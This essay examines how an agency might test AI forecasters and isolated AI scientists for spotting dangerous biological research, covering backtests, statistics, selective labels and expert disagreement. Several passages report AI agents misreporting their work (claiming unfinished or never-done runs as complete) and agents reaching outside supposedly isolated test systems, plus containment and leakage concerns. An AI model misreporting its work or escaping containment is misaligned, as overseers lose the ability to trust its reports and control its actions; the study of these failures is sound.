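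Talkie's small size limits what can be learned from its failures. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, it scored 20% to 23% on knowledge of historical periods, against 94% for Kimi K3 and 98% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A modern model with 7 billion parameters, about half talkie's size, scored 25.5%, so small size probably explains much of the gap. Talkie did better than the others at rating authentic period text as likely, which means it has learned the writing style of 1930 better than the knowledge of the time.

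If a researcher asks talkie whether a single bomb could ever destroy a city and it answers "no", this might mean that nobody could have foreseen the bomb in 1930, or only that talkie never learned the physics of 1930. A "yes" would be more interesting, but it could come from the leaked details about the war. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model for the summer of 2026 and think there is enough old text to train one that matches the original ChatGPT. Testing a series of such models could show whether foresight improves with size. But they would still be far weaker than the models an agency would use, so the agency couldn't use their scores to judge how far to trust its own forecaster.

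### A backtest for hazards

Nobody appears to have published a backtest of whether AI can identify dangerous research in advance, but researchers could base one on the tests above.

The organisers first need dangerous studies whose results came out after the model's cutoff. A study could count as dangerous if its results met one of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy and a panel judged that they could cause serious harm. The organisers then match each dangerous study with several harmless ones from the same year that used similar methods on the same kind of organism. For example, two teams might both have altered a farm-animal virus, but only one produced a version that spread more easily. This matching, which Sharma and colleagues' trial lacked, prevents a model from doing well just by recognising the name of a virus.

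For each study, the forecasting model gets the original proposal and a saved copy of the literature from the day the team submitted the proposal. A published abstract can't replace the proposal because it gives away the result. Before the test, the organisers ask the model what each study found, without showing it any evidence, and drop the studies it recognises. They can also test the model on some studies from just before its training cutoff. If its accuracy falls sharply at the cutoff, as Li and colleagues found when GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 forecast world events, the model was partly relying on memory.

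The forecaster then gives the probability that each study is dangerous, without being told how many are. For comparison, the organisers give the same documents to human reviewers and run a simple keyword rule on them. The panel that decides which studies were dangerous must not see the forecasts. The organisers should publish the rules and the cut-off for a "flag" before they start, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

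This design can measure a forecaster's sensitivity and specificity but not its precision in practice, because dangerous studies make up a much larger share of the test than of real proposals. Suppose a forecaster flags 14 of 20 dangerous studies and 2 of 20 harmless ones. In the test, 88% of its flags are correct. At an agency where one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, about one in 1,400 of its flags would be correct.

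### What twenty cases can show

A sensitivity of 14 in 20, or 70%, is also very uncertain. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, the Wilson method, uses the observed share *p*, the number of cases *n* and *z* = 1.96:

Interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a forecaster flags 14 of 20 dangerous studies, the confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%. Even if it raises no false alarms on 20 harmless studies, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. That uncertainty is easier to reduce because harmless studies are plentiful, and about 300 without a false alarm would lower that upper limit to 1%.

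A small difference between AI and human reviewers would be weak evidence that one is better. If the AI flagged 14 of the 20 and the humans 11, the AI might have caught five that the humans missed, and the humans two that the AI missed. Two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about 45% of the time.

Dangerous studies are too rare for the organisers to collect many more. Editors at the Nature Publishing Group raised concerns about roughly one submission in 2,600. At that rate, 20 cases would require about 53,000 papers, about as many as bioRxiv posted in English in 2024 and 2025. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take about 80 cases, or eight years of bioRxiv papers, and by then the model would be long out of date. The organisers could get more cases by counting milder results as dangerous, such as any unexpected new property in a microbe. But a forecaster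 that predicts mild surprises well might still miss the serious ones.

### Choosing cases with hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than the others did, and most did not notice that knowing it had affected their judgment.

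This hindsight bias could make a hazard backtest too easy in several ways. Organisers will think first of famous cases such as the ferret experiments, whose danger was plain enough to cause a scandal. When they choose harmless studies for comparison, they will tend to pick ones that look harmless. And when they assemble the evidence, they will include the papers that turned out to matter. A file on the atomic bomb compiled today would certainly contain Szilard's idea of a chain reaction. It would probably leave out the many other ideas physicists had at the time that led nowhere, though an official in 1934 would have had to sort through those too.

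The organisers can prevent much of this by leaving fewer choices to people who know the outcomes. They could take every proposal an agency received in a given year and assess the results of all of them, or of a random sample plus any that a reviewer had flagged. They could use a fixed search to gather the evidence for each proposal, and have researchers outside the field check the files without learning what the studies found.

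The backtest would still miss some cases, because it can include only research that went ahead, and the agency may have refused the most worrying proposals. Some studies may also be dangerous in ways that no panel has recognised yet. The test would count these as harmless, so a forecaster that correctly flagged one would lose points.

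## Previewing results with simulations and AI scientists

A backtest can use only completed research. For a new proposal, an agency could instead try to preview the result, that is, to learn something about it before anyone does the work. The four main ways to do this differ in how much of the research they involve doing.

| Kind of preview | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outcome from a written description | The likely result of one experiment | Surprises, and effects that nobody asked about |
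| Simulating the experiment | Results that follow from known rules | Anything the rules leave out |
| Testing a harmless stand-in | How a similar real material behaves | Behaviour that only the dangerous original has |
| Letting an AI scientist pursue the whole line of research in isolation | Where a series of results leads | Anything the AI scientist doesn't try |

A model could read the university team's plan to alter a farm-animal virus and predict whether any version will infect human cells more easily. A simulation could calculate how well the virus attaches to those cells. The team could also test for increased infection using a virus that can't reproduce. Or an AI scientist could carry out the project inside a sealed computer system, choosing each experiment based on the last one, and report where three years of work would have led.

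### Predicting an outcome from its description

*TasteVal* (2026) points out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it. Skipping the run saves computing time in ordinary research, and for a dangerous experiment it would also avoid the danger.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models can make such predictions. The benchmark has 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers that came out after March 2025. Specialists described what each research team did and measured, then asked for the result. Of the questions, 40% are multiple choice (three or four options), 28% require a number, and the rest require a written explanation. The researchers switched off web search so that the models couldn't look up the papers.

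The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, each answering questions in their own subfield, got about 20%. Both results are poor, because someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%, assuming each multiple-choice question has one right answer. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones.

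The experts were much better than the models at judging when their predictions were right. Experts and models both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their rating, and their stated confidence didn't track their accuracy any better. A reviewer therefore couldn't use these models' confidence to decide which predictions to trust.

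The models did better on questions that experts had rated predictable. An agency could ask experts to identify the predictable experiments and use a model only for those, but experts already answer those questions well, and there are few such questions. If experts averaged 20% overall and 5% on the least predictable questions, the group on which they scored 80% made up at most about a fifth of the questions. Scientists have less reason to propose an experiment when they already know how it will turn out.

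The models' accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average when specialists supplied relevant findings from earlier work, but it usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes first. An agency that wants a prediction should therefore have a specialist in the field assemble the evidence.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, also found only moderate skill. It tested twelve frontier models on 100 public tasks from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The models' scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.478 on Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the results is exactly right and 0 when it is unrelated to the true order. These scores can't be compared directly with SciPredict's percentages, but a reviewer who relied on the models' predictions would often rank the wrong experiment first.

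Current models are better at predicting experiments in machine learning. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to existing programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict how each change would affect the program's score. Over 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the actual effects (an R² of 0.49). R² varied widely by task. It was 0.94 for classifying abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

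Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When the true effect was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Much of this underestimation is what a sensible forecaster would produce. Someone who lacks part of the information should keep predictions close to the average, so extreme results will usually turn out more extreme than predicted. The published figures imply that actual effects averaged about 80% of the size Opus 5.5 predicted (0.49 ÷ 0.61, where 0.61 is the slope of its predictions against the true effects). Its predictions were therefore slightly too extreme, and scaling them up would make them less accurate. But a reviewer assessing hazards still can't rule out an extreme result when the prediction is modest.

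All these tests concern experiments that someone has already designed. Forecasting when an advance will arrive is a different task, and Wu and colleagues found that models did no better than chance at it.

### Where simulations and stand-ins can be relied on

A simulation calculates a result from rules about how the parts of a system behave. It is most trustworthy when scientists know the rules well and have checked the simulation against real cases similar to the new one.

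Nuclear physics shows both what previewing results can achieve and how it can fail. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but correctly calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954, American weapon designers expected about 6 megatons from a test called Castle Bravo and got 15. They understood most of the physics very well but had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and now relies on simulations, which its laboratories can compare with records of more than 1,000 past explosions.

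Nobody has records like that for a virus that doesn't exist yet. A computer model fitted to data from a real system, often called a digital twin, can fill gaps between known measurements but becomes unreliable further away from them. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) describes this limit in its own test of AI agents, where a twin supplies the measurements for one of six research problems. The other five use recorded measurements from real laboratories, so an agent can't learn about materials that nobody has measured, which are the ones a hazard preview needs to cover.

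A biological simulation may model one step accurately but be useless for answering the whole question. It might predict fairly well how an altered protein attaches to a cell, but whether a virus spreads between people also depends on how it survives in the air, where it grows in the body and how the immune system responds. For now, researchers can determine most of that only by experimenting on living organisms.

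A stand-in gives real physical evidence, but its safety and usefulness depend on what it replaces. In the H5N1 experiments, ferrets replaced people, but the researchers still had to make the altered virus. Replacing the pathogen itself with a virus that can't reproduce removes most of the danger. However, a stand-in is often harmless because it lacks the property that reviewers most need to know about. A virus that can't reproduce can show whether an alteration helps the virus enter cells, but not whether the altered virus would spread.

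In some fields, even specialists can't predict results that a simple trial would settle. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 experts who predicted which of two versions of a web page would do better with real visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, about what chance would produce, and a majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Yet they agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.53. By the paper's calculation, the 15 experts were equivalent to fewer than two independent judgments. Virology is very different from web design, but a panel whose members all learned the same rules of thumb could also agree about whether a study is safe and be wrong.

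### How well AI scientists do research

An AI scientist could reveal where a project goes after its first results, which a prediction about a single experiment can't. To be useful for this, it has to do the research about as well as the people whose work it is previewing.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public, so it couldn't look up the answers. For each question, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The papers' original authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. They rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

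The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Each run used less than half of its model budget. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

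Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions a good study would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition. The standard was strict, since a single missing record meant failure. If the threshold had been 90% of the scientific conditions, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded on 4 of the 15 problems. GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge, so it graded its own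 submissions.

Models are quickly getting better at writing papers whose claims match their code and records. When Lee and colleagues checked for this, none of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers passed, but four from its successor, Opus 5.5, did. GPT-5.6 Sol had six papers pass and GPT-6 Astra had 11.

Agents do better when they have a precisely defined goal. In Wen and Liu's test, an agent has a limited number of measurements to find promising materials, reactions or biological designs, and must then predict which untested ones will do well. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its trials. Agents are much weaker at explaining why something happens. In *EurekaBench* (2026), seven agents scored between 12.9% and 29.8% at finding the mechanism behind an observation, against 63.7% for a human scientist. *EurekaBench* also reports that agents tended to tune numbers to fit the data, while human scientists looked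 for an explanation that would hold elsewhere.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes an agent that chose its own questions and produced five finished papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low and judged them acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but not acceptable for a main conference. Nobody compared the AI reviewers' standards with human decisions.

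AI companies make stronger claims about their own systems. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though the model's 81-page technical document doesn't mention this. Anthropic pointed to Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. Both claims could be true even if agents still can't complete an open-ended study alone, because a good assistant can save weeks without choosing the research direction.

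The tests by Kirgis and Lee involve research that agents can do entirely on a computer. To preview a biology project, an AI scientist would have to either use simulations, which would limit the accuracy of its conclusions, or control a physical laboratory. In a laboratory it would be doing the dangerous research itself, and the agency would be relying on the building to contain whatever it produced.

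### When the AI scientist finds nothing

Suppose an AI scientist spends a week on the farm-animal virus project in isolation and finds no danger. How reassuring that is depends on how often it would have found a danger that was there. If it never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance of danger is:

Chance after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the chance of danger before the search and *s* is the share of real dangers that the AI scientist would find. Starting from a 10% chance of danger, the results are:

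| Share of real dangers it would find | Chance of danger after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 9.5% |

If a strong AI scientist looks for a danger and finds nothing, the estimated risk falls by a factor of nine. If a weak one finds nothing, the estimate barely changes, but the agency now has an official finding that the research is safe.

Some agents also overstate what a failed search means. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agent tried several ways of detecting when a model's data had changed, and when none worked, it argued that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A hazard reviewer who read only the agent's conclusion would not have known that it rested on the agent's own failed attempts.

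Agents can also report that a search is complete when it isn't. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its schedule, and then checked its progress against that schedule instead of the original plan. It reported that all 41 runs were done.

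Long projects make this worse because every step has to work. Li (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, notes that moderate failure rates at each step lead to very low completion rates. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time would reach a dangerous result 20 steps away in only about 36% of attempts.

Running the agent many times should help. If each run had a 20% chance of finding a danger and the runs were independent, ten runs would find it 89% of the time. But runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and the review also cites evidence that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. All ten runs could miss a danger outside that range.

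Finding a danger may be easier than writing a good paper, because the agent needs to reach only one dangerous result. An agent that fails the conference standard might therefore still find hazards. It is most likely to find dangers it can measure and search for, as in Wen and Liu's tasks. Agents could also report hazards that don't exist. *DISCERN* (2026) illustrates how small errors in an agent's handling of data can grow into a false scientific lead, and a false lead about a hazard could stop useful research.

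### When the preview creates the hazard

The main objection to previewing research is that a successful preview can create the danger it is meant to detect. A one-word prediction about a virus is of little use to an attacker, but an AI scientist that completes the project produces the whole method, which an attacker could use. More informative previews therefore tend to be more useful to attackers as well as reviewers.

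Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that used AI to design drugs, ran into this problem in 2022. Its software normally helped chemists find useful molecules, but before a conference talk about misuse, its researchers had it look for harmful ones instead. In under six hours it was producing designs for deadly molecules, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The researchers described the exercise in a journal article, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). A King's College London summary, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), describes it as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

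The researchers wanted to know whether someone could misuse their software. The exercise showed that someone could, but running it also left designs for poisons on a company computer. A chemist who knew the software could probably have predicted the result without running it, though a prediction might not have persuaded anyone to act.

In *A different shade of grey* (2022), Chris von Csefalvay called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough of them. He has a point, because the designs were only predictions that certain molecules would be toxic, and someone would still have to make the molecules. The preview showed that the software could propose molecules it rated as deadly, but only a physical experiment could have shown whether the ratings were right.

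### Letting only the verdict out

One reply to the objection is that the dangerous details never need to leave the isolated system. The AI scientist would do the research there and report only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" to the agency. The operators would then erase everything else.

This depends on the isolation working. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems from supposedly isolated tests. An AI scientist working on hazards would need stronger containment than those tests had, because a leak could release the results the system was built to contain.

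Even without a leak, verdicts reveal information. A single verdict of "dangerous" reveals little except that there is something to find. But 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so someone who submitted many slightly different proposals might use the verdicts to identify the dangerous one. The operators would have to limit how many similar proposals anyone can submit.

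The bigger difficulty is that reviewers can't check a bare verdict. Lee and colleagues could tell that 114 of their 135 submissions were untrustworthy only because they had the code and logs as well as the papers. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done. None of these faults would show in a one-word answer. If the verdict was "not dangerous", reviewers couldn't tell a thorough search from one that crashed early. If it was "dangerous", the applicants would lose their funding without learning whether the system had studied their actual plan, and couldn't point out a mistake.

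The agency could let a few trusted experts inspect the records inside the isolated system. The experts could then catch many of these faults, but they would also learn whatever the AI scientist had discovered, and they couldn't erase it from their memories.

Part of the checking doesn't require anyone to see the results. In Wen and Liu's benchmark, the simulated laboratory records every measurement in a log that the agent can't change, and a separate program with no network connection grades the work. A hazard preview could confirm in the same way that the AI scientist ran the experiments it had planned, and release only that confirmation with the verdict. Wen and Liu's grading program can also judge the agent's conclusions because it has the right answers, but nobody has those for a new line of research.

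The agency could partly make up for this by testing the AI scientist on harmless projects whose results are known but unpublished, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their two papers. The share of these results it reaches would give outside reviewers an estimate of *s*, the share of real dangers it would find, without showing them anything dangerous. The estimate would be accurate only if dangerous results are about as hard to find as the harmless ones in the test. For a new kind of danger, nobody could know that in advance.

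## Comparing AI with human reviewers when the danger is never observed

An agency choosing between an AI forecaster and its current reviewers can learn very little from comparing their track records. If reviewers refuse a proposal, nobody does the research, so nobody learns whether it would have been dangerous. If they approve it, the agency finds out what the team discovered, but a resulting disaster might come decades later.

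### What refused proposals hide

Researchers who study automated decisions call this the selective labels problem, because people's past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the usual example, bail. The court can see whether a released defendant comes back for trial or commits another crime, but it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and lending.

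A model trained on such records estimates the wrong probability, a problem that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes formally. We want P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y given what we know about a case, X. The model instead learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of that outcome among cases where a person's decision, D = 1, let us observe it.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 proposals to alter animal viruses, and 50 of them would produce a dangerous result. Its reviewers refuse 100 proposals, including 40 of the dangerous ones. Ten of the 900 approved projects turn out to be dangerous, so a model trained on their results would estimate the rate of dangerous results at 1.1%, although the rate among all proposals is 5%. The lower rate holds only while reviewers keep refusing proposals like those 100. If the model replaced the reviewers, it could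 approve them.

The same gap distorts any comparison between the model and the reviewers. When they disagree about a study, the agency can see who was right only if the reviewers approved it, because a refused study produces no results. A model that agreed with the reviewers about the 900 approved proposals but would have approved all 100 refused ones would therefore look exactly as good as the reviewers.

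Himabindu Lakkaraju and her colleagues, who helped to define the problem in 2017, found a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Applying it to research would require a strict committee that refuses, say, 20% of proposals and a lenient one that refuses 5%, with proposals assigned to them at random. The AI would then refuse another 15% of the lenient committee's proposals, to match the strict committee's 20%, and researchers would compare the dangerous results from the remaining proposals with those from the proposals the strict committee approved. But the July 2026 policy sets up only one outside panel, and each university committee sees only its own university's work. Researchers would also learn nothing about the 5% that even the lenient committee refuses, which are probably the proposals that matter most.

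Reviewers may also know things that are not in the file. An official might approve an alarming plan because she knows that the laboratory is unusually careful, and a model trained only on the plan and its harmless result will learn that alarming plans are safe. When decision-makers have such private knowledge, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers about whether an algorithm would do better than they do. An exact answer requires that the recorded information fully explain which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case have some chance of approval. A funding lottery would meet the second condition for borderline proposals, but not for the worst ones.

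### What a clean record proves

Reviewers could point out that none of the projects they approved has caused a disaster. If each project has a chance *p* of causing one, the chance that *n* independent projects all pass safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

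By the same arithmetic, 30 years without a laboratory accident are compatible with a yearly risk near 10%, and 50,000 approved projects without a disaster are compatible with a rate of 6 in 100,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an agency would need about 3 million projects without a disaster, which would take 60 years at 50,000 a year.

Comparing two reviewers takes far longer. Suppose each project that human reviewers approve has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and an AI system halves that risk. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, each would have to approve about 47 million projects. An agency of that size would take more than 900 years to approve that many, and dozens of disasters would have happened by then.

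The bound assumes that all the projects carry the same risk. If ten of the 50,000 involved making viruses more transmissible, the record of the other 49,990 is almost irrelevant to them, and ten safe projects are compatible with a disaster rate of up to 26%. The bound is also valid only if people can recognise a disaster's cause. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, so there is no agreement on whether virology research has already caused a disaster.

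### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Since experience can't establish a very low risk, an agency might rely on a detailed analysis instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it shouldn't take the resulting number at face value. An analysis gives the chance of disaster if its own argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

Chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

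In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it is flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk, making the total about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of the share of papers with serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety case that was flawed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth by creating a strange form of matter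 was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

Part of the reassurance about the collider came from the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived billions of years of similar natural collisions. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. The flaw had hidden no danger, but the collider had already run for five years before anyone knew that.

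Some physicists have given much smaller estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of whether Europe's Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. But if his argument had even a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw left a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the two together would give a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of disaster, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

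This reasoning is weakest in its estimate of the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to make. That chance amounts to the one someone should assign with no analysis at all. For a study of how wheat roots absorb water, it is tiny, and a flawed safety report doesn't make the study more dangerous. For a study that aims to make a flu virus spread more easily, one in 1,000 might be too low. So the argument matters mainly where someone can already describe how the harm would happen.

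An AI system could assign a risk of "one in a billion" to thousands of proposals a day. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that fewer than one in 1,000 of its analyses has a serious flaw would require checking about 3,000 of them and finding no serious flaws. The same standard applies to human committees, and no committee has checked 3,000 of its own analyses either.

Ord and colleagues recommend having other people reach the answer by an independent route. Two independent analyses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, would both be flawed one time in a million, which cuts the risk contributed by flaws from one in a million to one in a billion. But if the second analysis is flawed half the time that the first one is, that risk falls only to one in two million. Two language models with shared blind spots are probably closer to the second case, so a human analyst may be a more useful check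 on a model than another model is.

### Tests that don't need a disaster

Researchers can test a forecaster on other things and hope that the results say something about disasters.

An AI's scores on harmless early milestones would show whether it understands the science, but they may reveal little about how well it forecasts catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But the median expert had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Equal scores on the near-term questions can't show which group's extinction forecast was more accurate.

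Planted cases test more directly whether a reviewer notices danger. Airport scanners sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into an image of ordinary luggage, both to test screeners and to keep them alert. If a reviewer catches all of 60 planted cases, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that she misses fewer than one in 20 cases of that kind. However, people can only plant dangers they have already thought of. A planted proposal may also read differently from a real one, and a language model might pick up on that without understanding the danger. The people writing planted proposals would also have to keep them general, because a convincing and detailed plan for a dangerous virus would itself be a hazard.

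Ord and colleagues suggest that if an estimate of catastrophic risk also predicts how often smaller disasters should happen, people can compare that prediction with the record. A forecaster could predict how many laboratory workers will be infected by the pathogens they study, or how often containment equipment will fail. This would test its knowledge of how laboratories operate in practice, which a research proposal doesn't describe. But small and large accidents can have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers were reassured by a falling rate of personal injuries, which mostly measures slips and falls. Laboratories also report accidents voluntarily, so a forecaster might learn which laboratories report honestly rather than which are unsafe. Accident records also don't help test forecasts of deliberate misuse.

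Researchers can also test a screen by rewording a proposal and checking whether the verdict changes. This test takes the least effort and needs no right answers, so it works on refused proposals too. Researchers can also check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. A forecaster that gives a 2% chance of a dangerous result by 2028 and a 1% chance by 2031 must be wrong about at least one of them. Passing this test proves very little, because a system that calls every proposal safe would also pass.

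### How far experts agree

The remaining option is to compare the AI with a panel of experts who have far more time than ordinary reviewers. If the AI's verdicts match the panel's, the agency can use it to get something close to the panel's judgment in minutes. The agency still won't know whether the panel is right, and an AI that detects a danger the panel missed will be scored as wrong.

The members of a panel also have to agree with each other. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, the study in which experienced reviewers gave widely varying risk ratings to four student projects, also asked them to consider eight possible measures for each project, such as more training, closer monitoring or stopping the work. Two reviewers picked at random agreed about whether to recommend a measure 60% of the time, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin.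 They agreed more often (81%) about changing or stopping a project, mainly because few of them wanted to do either. When asked what share of synthetic biology has the potential to be dual-use research of concern, the reviewers gave answers from 3% to 100%. Their risk ratings varied as much as those of students with much less training.

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* calculates how disagreement among experts could affect a committee of five, the minimum that US rules require. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on insects that carry viruses to crops wanted to stop it. If they represent experts generally, the chance that a committee contains nobody who would stop it is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or 24%. For a project on making psilocybin in bacteria, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51%. An AI that recommended stopping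 either project might look alarmist or sensible depending on which committee the agency compared it with.

The study probably overstates how much reviewers disagree in real reviews, because its reviewers worked alone and couldn't question the students, and the researchers chose projects that were neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous. The researchers want future studies to include clear cases as benchmarks. Until someone runs such a study, we won't know whether experts agree about the worst proposals, where agreement would be most useful.

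Expert agreement can help fill the gap left by refused proposals, which have no observed outcomes. Developers can train a model on expert decisions where experts nearly always agree, and on observed outcomes everywhere else. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this approach in simulated decisions about reports of child abuse, where it did best in every case except its known failure mode. The risk is that if all the experts share a mistake, the model would learn it as fact. In hazard review, a model trained this way could judge familiar dangers well but not new ones.

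### AI against skilled human forecasters

On general questions about politics, economics and world events, the best AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Two months later, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

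*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best bots, but by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the two teams was about 20 points.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer, disputes the July result. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

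A more important objection for hazard forecasting is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested on the benchmark had beaten the market price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Copying a good price is sensible when there is one, but there is no market on whether a university team's virus study will turn out to be dangerous.

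### Whether that skill carries over to rare hazards

Some of AI's forecasting ability should carry over to research hazards. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, since half an hour of its work would take him a week. A hazard forecaster could use that ability to find out how often similar experiments succeeded and how many other laboratories are close to the same result.

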